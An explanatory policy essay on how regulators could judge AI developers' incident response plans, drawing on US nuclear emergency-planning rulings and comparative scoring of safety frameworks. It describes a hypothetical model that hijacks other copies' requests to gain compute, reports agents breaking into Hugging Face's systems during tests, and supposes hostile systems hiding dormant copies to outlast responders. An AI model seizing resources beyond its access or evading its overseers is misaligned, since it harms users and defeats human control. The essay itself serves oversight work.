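# Judging AI developers' incident response and safety plans when there is no absolute standard

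## What is being judged, and why no number settles it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write two kinds of document about the serious harm their models could cause. A safety framework is published and describes how the developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks. An incident response plan sets out in advance who detects, decides, contains, notifies and repairs when something goes wrong. A regulator who reads either one has to decide whether it is adequate, meaning good enough for the developer to go ahead with a model or keep it running. No law or institute has fixed the level such a plan must reach, so the regulator needs another way to judge it.

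### Frameworks and plans

Companies began to publish frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that by December 2025 twelve companies had one and twenty had agreed to write one. A framework typically lists capabilities that would alarm the developer, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, the tests that would reveal them, and the safeguards required if they appear. Most of this happens before any harm. The incident response plan applies when prevention has failed, because a dangerous model passed the tests or a model became dangerous after release.

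The two overlap, since a framework often has a passage on incidents, though it can be thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the then-current version of Anthropic's policy 50% for defining escalation procedures for incidents. Anthropic had written that it "will develop" procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving its models' weights and for severe jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards), but said little about what its staff would do. Companies mostly keep their detailed plans internal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI says that it has formal plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. An outsider who has read only the frameworks may therefore not have seen a response plan.

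### One incident, stage by stage

An incident response has seven stages: detect, classify, decide, contain, notify, recover and learn. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical case that passes through all of them.

A language model with internet access, Model D, has been on the market for a week. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with what users asked. Nobody knows why yet. A user has set one copy of the model to work on a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, that copy has broken into the stream of requests to the other copies and is replacing users' questions with its own.

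Detection depends on users marking answers as unsatisfactory and large customers complaining. Only about one in ten bad answers reaches a human reader, because the rest go straight into other software. An automatic limit closes the service to all but a short list of essential customers once 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. If that means 3% of all answers, the limit takes effect late. While 15% of answers are bad, users can mark at most 1.5% of all answers, and the marked share can reach 3% only when the share of bad answers has doubled to 30%, at about 3 am.

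The night team then has to classify the event. By 5 am it has noticed that the stray answers all concern biological data, has learned from a few customers that they never sent such requests, and has concluded that somebody hacked the service. It does not yet know that the hacker is the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued on 16 October by the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence (NIST, NSA and CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Actions that an outside attacker induced do not count, so at 5 am nobody can say whether Model D's case qualifies. Severity is no easier to classify. Microsoft notes in its guidance that wrong medical advice and wrong trivia from the same model are different risks, and the Institute for Security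 and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting act, there is still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the decision falls to the leader of the night team. The playbook allows an emergency shutdown without their approval, and the team leader orders one. Much of a plan's value lies in provisions like this. O'Brien and colleagues want a plan to set in advance who may act, who stands in when senior people are unavailable, and which measures take effect automatically. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a self-described early-stage proposal, would leave diagnosis to experts and let accountable officials choose which trade-offs society should accept, partly because the developer has strong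 commercial reasons to settle quickly on a convenient explanation. But those officials would decide between the 24th and the 48th hour, and Model D's team has only until breakfast. The developer therefore almost has to make the first shutdown decision, though somebody else could well decide whether to restart.

Shutting Model D down contains the incident. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said containment can be harder when an agent has access to many tools and connected services, because isolating one machine may not stop it (summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The team notifies its government contacts and the companies that supply its computing power, and later its customers. Recovery is slow. Tests show that Model D itself did the hacking, so the company keeps it off, cancels planned training and will not restore an older model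 until it has checked that model for the same behaviour. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the October guidance, under which a developer would also replay the incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. In the learning stage, the company shares the details with its rivals and presses them to keep comparably large models off the internet until a test for such behaviour exists.

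### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Information sharing is continuous and mostly voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings with one another before anything has happened, as when one company warns another about a new jailbreak. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority of an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering under time pressure, led by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff. In the Model D case, the response includes nearly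 everything from the first complaint to the repair, and a report is one message sent during that period.

The Forum wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, with near misses reported voluntarily, and it warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Its members are the companies that would have to file these reports, so a reader may discount that advice somewhat. Their interest does not explain another point in the brief, that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. A company can respond very badly to an incident and still file every notice on time, and a regulator who checks only the notices will not find out.

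### What has followed the 2023 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues described "deployment corrections" that developers can use: blocking users, limiting how often they can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They took the sequence of steps from a 2012 NIST guide to computer security incidents. They said these tools work only where the developer controls access to the model, so they are largely useless once anyone can download it.

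Later work involved more people. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gave a government agency a role in containment. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and Japan's AI Safety Institute each adapted ordinary incident response to AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divided the extreme case, an AI system outside anyone's control, into accidents and systems that work to defeat their responders. He proposed automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can follow. For systems that work to defeat their responders, he proposed escalating measures that officials authorise deliberately.

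The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA fills a gap that few people saw in 2023. *Deployment Corrections* covers models already on the market, but the agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, did so during OpenAI's internal tests, so withdrawing a product would not have helped. The guidance's ten voluntary practices therefore cover training and evaluation, including limits on what an agent can access and conditions for restarting it.

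Practice lags behind this. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, describes current response practices as "fragmented and sometimes improvised". In *Thought for the week* (2026), Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on cyber incidents, writes that not many organisations have updated their playbooks for AI.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose Model D's developer had given its plan to a regulator before release. The regulator could have applied an absolute standard, which is a fixed level that a plan must reach regardless of what other companies do. For instance, it could have required the developer to take a misbehaving model offline within thirty minutes in 99 out of 100 rehearsals.

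The regulator could instead have used qualitative criteria, such as whether the plan names a person who may order a shutdown at night and says how to reach affected companies promptly. Emergency planners call each such requirement a planning standard. A third option is to compare the plan with other developers' plans or with current good practice, which makes the standard relative. In a process test, the regulator sets aside the plan's content and checks how the developer made and maintains it, including whether staff modelled the threats and ran drills, and whether outsiders tested the controls by attacking them.

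The same plan can pass one test and fail another. Model D's developer meets the criteria because it has both an automatic limit and a named decision-maker, and it compares well with a rival that has neither. But it fails the thirty-minute rule by hours. The result of a process test would depend on whether anybody had rehearsed with the 3% limit, because one drill with realistic figures could have shown how late the limit triggers.

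Under the AI laws now in force, developers have to produce frameworks or plans. None of those laws gives a pass mark.

### Why nobody has a number for the whole plan

Plans contain many numbers, such as the 3% limit, and a regulator could set others, such as the hours allowed for notifying a victim. It is much harder to find a number that would settle whether a whole plan is adequate.

One reason is that severe events are rare. O'Brien and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and they wrote in 2023 that such risks had no direct precedents. A clean record proves little, because a developer whose true chance of a catastrophe was one in ten each year would still get through three years without one 73 times in 100. Lesser incidents are now common enough to count. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue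 AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's executive estimates that four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of them between July and October 2026. These incidents are evidence of how often controls fail, but even 80 of them would not settle how a company would cope with something a thousand times worse.

No one knows in advance which accident the plan will have to handle, either. A fire brigade's response time is a useful measure because fires resemble one another. The October guidance lists agents that move physical machinery without authorisation, make financial transactions or contact outsiders, and each of these requires different people and different controls. The system's behaviour matters too. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and restart when responders relax. A shutdown time from a drill with a passive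 fault would not show how well the plan handles such a system.

The benefit of a measure also depends on circumstances. If a user is getting a pathogen design from a model, closing the account may be enough. If the user has already circulated the design, closing the account is too late, though restrictions may still stop the next person. In the Model D case, the company first keeps a short list of essential customers connected, which spares them harm. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, the company considers the same exception but rejects it because attackers could break into the exempt accounts. Security teams sometimes delay acting against an intruder to learn who it is and how to keep it out, and a sudden shutdown can hurt people whose services depend on the model. A score that rewarded fast shutdowns would therefore be wrong in some cases, which nobody could identify in advance.

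AI also changes so quickly that a pass mark set in the spring might describe a different product by the autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour within a year. A model can also change in effect without retraining. In a third invented case from *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises the number of requests that users may send per hour, and tools that turn the model into an autonomous agent, previously too halting to use, start to work. Revising the mark often enough would help, but existing guidance already has trouble keeping up. In a report described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture" when organisations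 apply them to AI.

All these difficulties concern scoring the plan. Limiting the risk from the whole activity, for example by setting a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty accident, is a separate idea with serious defenders.

### Five positions and three questions

That limit on risk is one of five positions on how to judge developers. A second is to judge each plan on its own against planning standards. American nuclear regulators do this by looking for "reasonable assurance", meaning confidence that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency. A third is to compare developers and hold the rest to the standard of the better ones. A fourth, the British approach, is to ask whether a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The fifth is to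 put little trust in documents and judge developers by their demonstrated performance in exercises and real incidents.

Three questions divide them. The most basic is whether good plans predict good responses. If they don't, a regulator who grades plans is judging only how well they are written. The second is whether comparing developers is informative. Rivals' plans might show what a developer could have done and did not, but even the best developer may have a gap that all the others share. The third is whether the judge can see enough, since the companies being judged hold the detailed plans, the drill results and the logs of past incidents.

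## Judging each plan on its own: the American nuclear rule

Since 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants in the United States, has checked each plant's emergency plan against a list of qualitative requirements. It does not rank the plan against other plants' plans or set a number of people the plan must save. A regulator of AI developers could adopt the same method quickly, because the method does not require rivals' plans or an agreed level of risk.

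### What the 1980 rule requires

Until 1979 nuclear regulators gave emergency planning little attention because they assumed that safety equipment and competent management made it unlikely that anyone would need a plan (NRC, 1988). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted, ended that assumption. In June 1980 Congress told the NRC to make an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence, and the agency issued its rule that August.

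Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, circulated the rule to a licensing board the same week. It allows the agency to license a reactor only if it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. "Can" covers equipment, staff and training, while "will" covers whether the people with roles in the plan would perform them. The dispute over the Shoreham plant centered on the second requirement.

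The finding depends on whether the plan meets sixteen planning standards in section 50.47(b) of the NRC's regulations. Planners must assign responsibilities, keep enough staff on every shift, arrange outside help, train responders and decide who keeps the plan up to date. The operator needs a standard scale for classifying emergencies, procedures for notifying officials and residents, working communications, advance instructions for the public and instruments for tracking a release. The remaining standards cover emergency facilities, a range of protective actions, limits on emergency workers' exposure, medical care for contaminated casualties, recovery, and exercises, after which the operator must correct any failings found.

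The standards use words such as "adequate", "prompt" and "timely", which reviewers could hardly apply without more detail. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the government's response to disasters, provided that detail in *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (1980), usually known as NUREG-0654. The two agencies set out evaluation criteria under each standard and wrote that they regard all the standards as essential to an adequate plan. The NRC had taken most of the standards from a 1974 checklist, and an industry representative encouraged it to put them into the regulation to make the rule less ambiguous.

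The guidance also sets the distances that plans must cover. Within about 10 miles of a plant, planners prepare to shelter or evacuate people from a radioactive plume. Within about 50 miles, they prepare to protect food and water, for instance by moving cows from pasture to stored feed. A task force chose the 10-mile radius because, in most accidents that melt the core, doses beyond it would stay below the level that calls for protective action. In the worst accidents, people farther out would also need protection, and responders would have to extend the measures prepared nearer the plant.

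The NRC and FEMA split the reviewing. FEMA reviews state and local governments' plans and checks whether those governments have the staff, training and equipment to carry them out. The NRC does the same for the operator's plan, reviews FEMA's findings and makes the licensing decision. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding is a rebuttable presumption, meaning it stands unless somebody disproves it. This split matches the responsibilities in an accident, when plant staff try to stop the release while police and county officials close roads and move people.

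An operator whose plan misses a standard can still keep its licence if it shows that the deficiency is not significant for its plant, that it has taken adequate interim measures to compensate, or that there is another compelling reason to run the reactor. If the NRC finds that a working plant no longer meets the test, the operator has four months to correct the deficiencies. If they remain after that, the agency must decide whether to shut the reactor or take some other step. The NRC considered and rejected automatic shutdown in 1980, but kept the power to close a plant at once when public safety requires it.

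The NRC later concluded from this 120-day period that even a major deficiency in emergency planning does not automatically raise a substantial safety issue during the first four months. It treated such a deficiency as less urgent than a major fault in the emergency core cooling system, which would justify immediate shutdown.

### Numbers for the parts

Under the rule, an operator must be able to notify state and local officials within fifteen minutes of declaring an emergency, and those officials must be able to alert the public within fifteen minutes after that. The second limit covers only the alert, as the NRC (1986) explained in a letter to FEMA about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, correcting a common belief that it was a deadline for moving residents to safety. Officials must be capable of sounding the sirens that fast, but in slower accidents they may take longer to decide.

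In the notice that Cutchin circulated, the NRC conceded that the technical basis for the number was open to dispute, that the cost could be significant and that such a fast alert might never be needed. It defended the number on the grounds that it had to set some limit and that alerting people street by street would take several hours. NUREG-0654 put the time between the start of an accident and a major release at between half an hour and several hours. The two fifteen-minute periods add up to half an hour, so in the fastest accidents residents might hear the sirens after the release had begun.

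Evacuation has no such limit. The NRC's appeal board had held in an earlier case, about the Zimmer plant in Ohio, that no rule sets a time for clearing the 10-mile zone. The board added that planners must still consider how efficiently people could leave and give officials realistic estimates of how long it would take. A plan doesn't fail because its estimate is high, but the estimate helps officials decide what to do in an emergency. If they know that evacuation would take six hours and the plume will arrive in two, they can tell people to stay indoors.

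The rule sets numbers for the size of the planning zones, the speed of the first alert and the frequency of exercises, but not for how much radiation the plan would spare residents, which is presumably what they care about most.

### The case for asking nothing more

If the NRC had required every operator to show that it could evacuate its zone in four hours, the result would have depended mostly on the roads and the population, which the planners did not choose and cannot change. A plant near a crowded beach could have failed despite having the best-trained responders in the country, and a plant in a sparsely populated area could have passed with an out-of-date telephone list.

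A defender of the four-hour rule could reasonably reply that people on the beach would be in the plume for longer, however hard the planners had tried, and that perhaps nobody should run a reactor there. The NRC's position was that other rules deal with this objection. It judges the site and the reactor's design separately, and a plan is an additional layer of protection against accidents that the design was supposed to prevent. On that view, a plan should be judged by whether it includes what responders at that particular place would need.

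To set a minimum reduction in radiation dose, the NRC would also have had to choose a specific accident, because the amount released, the wind and the time of day all change how much a plan reduces the dose. It declined to choose one and instead wanted plans that would work across a wide range of accidents. Its lawyers confirmed that a plan need not be built around the worst accident. If there were a single official accident, operators would have a strong incentive to prepare for it and neglect the others.

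Qualitative standards are also practical, because an operator whose plan fails one knows what to repair. A company told only that its plan ranks fifth out of eight still has to find out why. Regulators can also use a standard to identify a flaw that every plan shares. If no plant in the country had a way to alert residents at night, every plan would be deficient under the fifth standard, but regulators who only compared the plans with one another would not notice the problem.

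Outsiders can also argue about standards in a hearing. According to the NRC, a licensing board's April 1985 decision on Shoreham treated training, sheltering, schools, hospitals, conflicts of interest and human behaviour as separate disputes, each with its own findings. Another ruling, the NRC's *Partial Initial Decision on Suitability of Reception Centers* (1988), assessed just three places where evacuees would report. A county or a residents' group can contest a reception centre without first settling how much risk society should accept.

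This is a strong case, and it depends on the word "adequate" having a reasonably stable meaning.

### What "adequate" meant at Shoreham

Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York. Suffolk County at first supported the licence, then changed its mind and declined to take part in emergency planning, as did New York State. LILCO wrote a plan without them. Opponents argued that a private company had no legal authority to direct traffic, sound the sirens or advise the public, and a state court agreed with them on key functions.

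LILCO argued that officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. This became known as the realism argument. The governor had more or less admitted the point in a 1983 press release, saying that the state and county would help "to the extent possible" if the plant ran and something went wrong.

Two of the NRC's internal boards rejected the argument in 1985. Malsch (1986) reviewed their reasoning for the commissioners in *Commission Review of Shoreham Appeal Board Decision on the Realism and Immateriality*. The appeal board had reasoned that county officials could not pick up LILCO's plan at the last moment and carry it out, because the plan and its procedures filled several thick volumes, created more than 50 job titles and provided for evacuating up to about 160,000 people, including the patients of three hospitals. The licensing board had found that evacuation without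 traffic control would take about an hour and a half longer in good weather and three hours longer in bad weather.

Malsch, the NRC's acting general counsel, then had to explain how much delay the rule would tolerate, but he could not. He wrote that this was first of all a question of safety philosophy, which the law did not settle, and offered the commissioners three meanings of "adequate".

Under one standard, a plan would be adequate if the company had done everything reasonable and feasible in its circumstances. LILCO would very likely meet this standard, but residents would not be guaranteed any particular level of protection. Under a second, a plan would have to deliver what a company could ordinarily achieve with government cooperation. Malsch thought this was closest to existing practice, but any company planning alone would struggle to meet it, so local governments would nearly have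 a veto. Under a third, a plan would have to reduce the radiation dose by a certain minimum. Malsch called this the strictest approach and noted that neither the NRC nor FEMA used it.

These are very different tests. Six years after the rule took effect, when plants across the country were operating under it, the agency's own lawyer could present all three as possible readings of the rule's most important word. This is the best evidence that qualitative criteria can let a regulator put off deciding how much safety is enough.

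The Commission ruled later in 1986, in decision CLI-86-13. The draft order attached to Malsch's memo stated the Commission's approach most bluntly, providing that a plan need not "achieve a preset minimum radiation dose saving or a minimum evacuation time". The NRC described the issued decision in similar terms, saying that planning requirements have no fixed criteria of this sort and aim at "reasonable and feasible dose reduction under the circumstances". The Commission added that it might look favourably on a company's plan that could achieve dose reductions "generally comparable" to those possible with government help.

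That last phrase came close to a comparative test that used an imaginary cooperative plan as the standard. The NRC withdrew from this position the following year.

### An ideal plan and an adequate one

The 1987 rule set out how licensing boards should judge a company's plan when governments refuse to take part. The proposal drew about 11,500 individual letters, another 27,000 form letters, and petitions with some 16,300 signatures. Many of the writers thought the NRC had designed the rule to rescue Shoreham and Seabrook, the only two plants then awaiting a licence in such a dispute. The agency replied that the rule was general and guaranteed neither plant a licence.

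The rule's central distinction was between an ideal plan and an adequate one, which the NRC inferred from a 1980 law. In that law, Congress preferred a state or local plan that met all the NRC's standards, but where none existed, it allowed the agency to accept a state, local or company plan that gave reasonable assurance of public safety. Boards would apply the same sixteen standards to a company's plan, but would make allowance for what the company could not do without the governments' participation and for its efforts to compensate. They could also presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan in a real emergency, unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, such as a workable government plan.

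The agency said explicitly that there was no uniform "passing grade" other than adequacy, and that nobody would compare one plant's plan with another's. It read the "generally comparable" passage as not requiring anyone to calculate doses, either for the company's plan or for a hypothetical one. It added that a finding of adequacy for any plan counts as generally comparable to such a finding for any other, which makes all adequate plans equal by definition. A resident who wanted to know whether the Shoreham plan would protect people as well as a plan with full county support would learn only that both had been found adequate.

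The presumption about officials was reasonable. The NRC said that two centuries of American emergencies showed officials doing their utmost, and a county police force is very unlikely to ignore a radiation leak just to uphold a legal position. But officials' goodwill shows only that they will try to respond, not that they can respond well with a plan they have never practised. The NRC left that question to hearings on each plant. FEMA had told the NRC that it was reluctant to judge preparedness where governments took no part, because so much of the judgment would be guesswork. The NRC answered that FEMA could identify the guesswork and that the Commission would allow for it.

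In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the 1987 rule in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States*. The challengers had argued that the NRC deserved no deference on planning outside the plant. The court disagreed, because Congress had assigned the agency to decide whether emergency plans adequately protect the public. It also found no sign that Congress had ruled out the NRC's approach. The ruling is weak evidence that the NRC had defined adequacy well, because the judges were deciding who may define it.

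Seabrook opened, but Shoreham never went into commercial service. In 1989 LILCO agreed with New York State to close it, and the state later had it dismantled.

### Seabrook and the Carr letter

The Seabrook plant is near popular beaches, and some of its opponents argued that planners had to be able to shelter or evacuate everyone there within about half an hour. A lawyer for the plant's owners wrote a memorandum rejecting this and two other claims, and FEMA asked the NRC's lawyers for their opinion. The NRC agreed that the rules did not require evacuation within a set time or a guarantee that nobody would be harmed. But it rejected the owners' claim that planners need not prepare for an early release of radiation, because early releases were among the accidents that every plan must cover.

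In January 1990, while Seabrook's licence was still in dispute, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked the NRC pointed questions. The reply from Carr (1990), the NRC's chairman, is the clearest short statement of the approach, although he said he was giving general views and taking no position on Seabrook.

The congressman asked whether it mattered that a site was unusually difficult to evacuate. Carr said yes. An applicant must identify major obstacles, and NRC staff require a plan to include the arrangements and resources to deal with them. The congressman then asked whether it mattered that a plan would reduce radiation doses by less, and take longer to carry out, than plans for similar plants elsewhere. Carr answered that compliance is "not judged on a comparative basis". Landscape, weather and population differ too much between sites, and each plan must meet the regulations on its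 own.

The two answers are consistent, but only narrowly, because calling a site "unusually" difficult already compares it with other sites. Carr saw the difficulty as a reason to demand more from the planners, such as another bus contract, a better siren or a different route, but not to demand the same result. Even after the planners have made every arrangement that the NRC can reasonably ask for, some sites will take longer to evacuate than others, and that difference doesn't affect whether a plan passes the test. The later discussion of comparison considers whether AI developers differ from one another in the way that nuclear sites do.

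The subcommittee also asked where the standard of reasonable assurance came from, and whether it could be lower for a plant that was hard to evacuate. Carr replied that the legislative history did not show what level of risk Congress had in mind. Congress had written a flexible standard and expected the NRC to use its expertise. The NRC, in turn, determined the level from the facts of each case.

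In 1991 a second federal court rejected another argument for a stricter test. Seabrook's opponents had claimed that a plan must meet the sixteen standards and also a separate, more demanding requirement of "reasonable assurance." The court agreed with the NRC that conformity with the standards is how one judges reasonable assurance. By then, an American nuclear plan that met all the criteria did not have to pass any further test. *Proposed Amendments to 10 CFR Part 50* (Beckjord, 1991) recommended writing the link between the standards and reasonable assurance into the regulations to end the argument.

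### Seventy sites, seventy passes

Carr mentioned in passing that the United States had about 70 licensed sites with approved plans. Many of the sites presented some kind of evacuation difficulty. In every case, he wrote, the authorities had concluded that there was reasonable assurance.

The 100% pass rate has an innocent explanation. The NRC and FEMA worked with operators and governments until the difficulties were resolved, and Carr's list included only sites that had completed this process. Similarly, nearly everyone who holds a driving licence has passed a driving test, but we can't infer from this how many failed at the first attempt. If reviewers found twenty deficiencies in an average plan and had them all corrected, the test did a great deal of good even though every plan on the list passed.

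The less innocent explanation is that the criteria were flexible enough to accommodate any plan a determined operator was likely to produce. An operator could argue that a deficiency was not significant or that it had compensated for it. After 1987, it could also rely on the presumption that uncooperative officials would follow its plan. Failings found in an exercise also mattered less than one might expect. Beckjord explained that NRC case law reserved the term "fundamental flaw" for the failure of an essential element that only a significant revision of the plan could repair, and his staff proposed to limit challenges based on exercises to such flaws.

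The final pass rate cannot show which explanation is right. Answering that would require the first drafts, along with records of how many deficiencies each had, how long operators took to correct them and how many plants got their licences late as a result. The standards could stop a plan, since two boards rejected LILCO's plan for Shoreham. In the same case, the Commission reopened the question and then rewrote the instructions. On the available evidence, the test probably got missing parts added to plans, but it could not distinguish a good plan from one that was merely complete, and the NRC did not claim that it could.

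Indian Point, about 35 miles north of Manhattan, showed the same weakness. Malsch cited a 1983 decision about the plant, in which the Commission held that interim measures could be adequate even if they protected people less well than a fully compliant plan. After the attacks of September 2001, New York State hired James Lee Witt, a former head of FEMA, to review the plans for the area around the plant. In a report published in 2003, his firm concluded that the plans were not adequate to protect people from an unacceptable dose of radiation, particularly if a release was larger or faster than those in the usual exercises. Witt's team complained that the planners had aimed to comply with regulations when they should have started from a strategy for protecting people.

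That July, FEMA found that the plans did provide reasonable assurance, and the NRC accepted the finding. Witt's and FEMA's conclusions could both be correct, because Witt asked what would happen to people in a bad accident, while FEMA asked whether the authorities had met the federal criteria. A plan can meet those criteria even where a fast release would hurt many people, because the criteria set no limit on the number of people hurt.

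This gap matters less for the NRC than it would for an AI regulator. Carr told the subcommittee that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's fuel was perhaps one in 10,000 per year of operation, and that even then the safety systems would usually prevent lethal doses outside the plant in the first eight hours. At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one such accident a century. A loose test for an emergency plan may be tolerable when strict engineering rules make the plan so unlikely to be needed. No developer can offer a comparable figure for a frontier AI model, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that AI response plans will be used regularly. An AI regulator that borrowed only the sixteen standards would lack the engineering rules that make nuclear accidents unlikely.

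### Five standards rewritten for an AI developer

The standards themselves transfer rather well to AI. The table below turns five of the nuclear standards into questions about AI and applies them to the invented case of Model D. The questions are illustrative, and no regulator has adopted them.

| Nuclear planning standard | Counterpart question for an AI developer | Model D's developer |
|---|---|---|
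| The operator defines who responds on each shift and keeps enough staff at all times | Who may take a model offline at 3 am without senior approval, and is such a person always on duty? | Passes: the leader of the night team may order a shutdown |
| A standard scale classifies emergencies, partly from instrument readings | Which measurements raise an event to the next level of severity, and what must staff do at each level? | Passes in part: complaints trigger one automatic limit, but staff cannot tell what kind of event they face |
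| Procedures and message contents for notifying officials and the public are ready in advance | Whom does the developer warn, in what order and how soon, including companies whose systems the model has entered? | Passes in part: it has government contacts, but customers hear later |
| Planners have developed a range of protective actions and guidelines for choosing among them | What can staff do short of a full shutdown, and how do they choose? | Passes: it can restrict service to essential customers or shut the model down |
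| General plans for recovery exist | What must staff verify before restarting the model, and who approves the restart? | Passes in part: it tests models before restoring them, but nobody outside the company has to agree |

"Can and will" would matter most for the first row. At Shoreham the doubt was whether county officials would carry out a company's plan. At an AI developer, the night team might not switch off the main product if they expected a furious call from the chief executive, and the chief executive, waking at 6 am to find it off, might not let the decision stand. A reviewer could ask for a written promise that nobody will punish an employee for ordering a shutdown in good faith. That would give some assurance, though less than a record of people having ordered such shutdowns.

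Model D's developer does respectably in the table, and a reviewer might well call its plan adequate. But none of the five questions would have shown how late its 3% limit took effect. The NRC's treatment of evacuation suggests a sixth question that might: how long would each measure take, from the first sign of trouble, on realistic assumptions? As with evacuation, reviewers would not need to set a passing time. But to answer the question, someone at the company would have had to work out how many complaints a misbehaving model generates in an hour, and would have found the mistake during planning.

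## Judging developers against one another

The NRC found Seabrook's plan adequate without comparing it with any other plant's, but an AI regulator could compare several developers' plans. Suppose it asks six developers how long they would need, from the first sign of trouble, to take a misbehaving model offline at night. Five answer between ten and thirty minutes. Model D's developer calculates the time honestly and answers four hours. The regulator now knows which developer to contact first, without having decided beforehand how many minutes are acceptable.

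### What comparison offers a regulator

When one developer commits to a safety measure, others find it harder to call the same measure impractical or premature. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They found, for example, that the chip maker NVIDIA promises in its framework to hold regular safety drills that test its emergency response plans. A rival that tells its regulator the industry is too young for drills would have to explain why NVIDIA has committed to them.

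Comparison also helps a reviewer notice what is missing from a plan. The NRC's staff could check plans against their sixteen standards. An AI regulator has no established list, but it can assemble one from the plans themselves. If one plan names a deputy who can act when the head of security is unavailable and four do not, the regulator can ask those four companies who would act.

Comparison may also influence the developers themselves. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, expected that developers who want to look responsible would improve their frameworks after a poor public grade, or to be seen as the best, and that this could start a "race to the top". They also pointed out that regulators may one day have a legal duty to judge frameworks and will need time to learn how. That is perhaps the best reason to begin with comparison, since regulators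 can already read plans side by side and learn where they differ, whereas a theory of what makes a plan adequate may take years.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each with a checklist. To do well on risk tolerance, for instance, a company has to state the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). The groups count equally, but the criteria within each group have different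 weights. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers based their criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and they describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. A regulator can therefore use Anthropic's score to see how far its document was from that benchmark, but not to decide whether the company should be allowed to release a model. The score is for a policy dated May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but a company advised by the examiner has an obvious advantage.

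The overall scores are a poor guide to incident response, because only one of the 65 criteria deals with it directly. NVIDIA led on that criterion with 75%, thanks to its drills. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. NVIDIA's overall score was 16%, which put it in the bottom half, so a regulator who used the overall ranking to find a good model for response plans would have passed it over.

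### A framework made from everyone's best parts

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a framework would score if it combined the highest-scoring provision that any company had adopted on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, is 51%, nearly three times the median and 17 points above Anthropic's score. Even Anthropic, which scored highest, could therefore have improved considerably by adopting other companies' provisions.

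The amount to copy varies greatly between the four groups of criteria.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance a lot by borrowing practices from one another. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its policy, and OpenAI has a board committee that can review management's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Few other developers have anything similar, although banks and nuclear operators have had such arrangements for decades. A regulator could reasonably ask every developer which of these arrangements it lacks and why.

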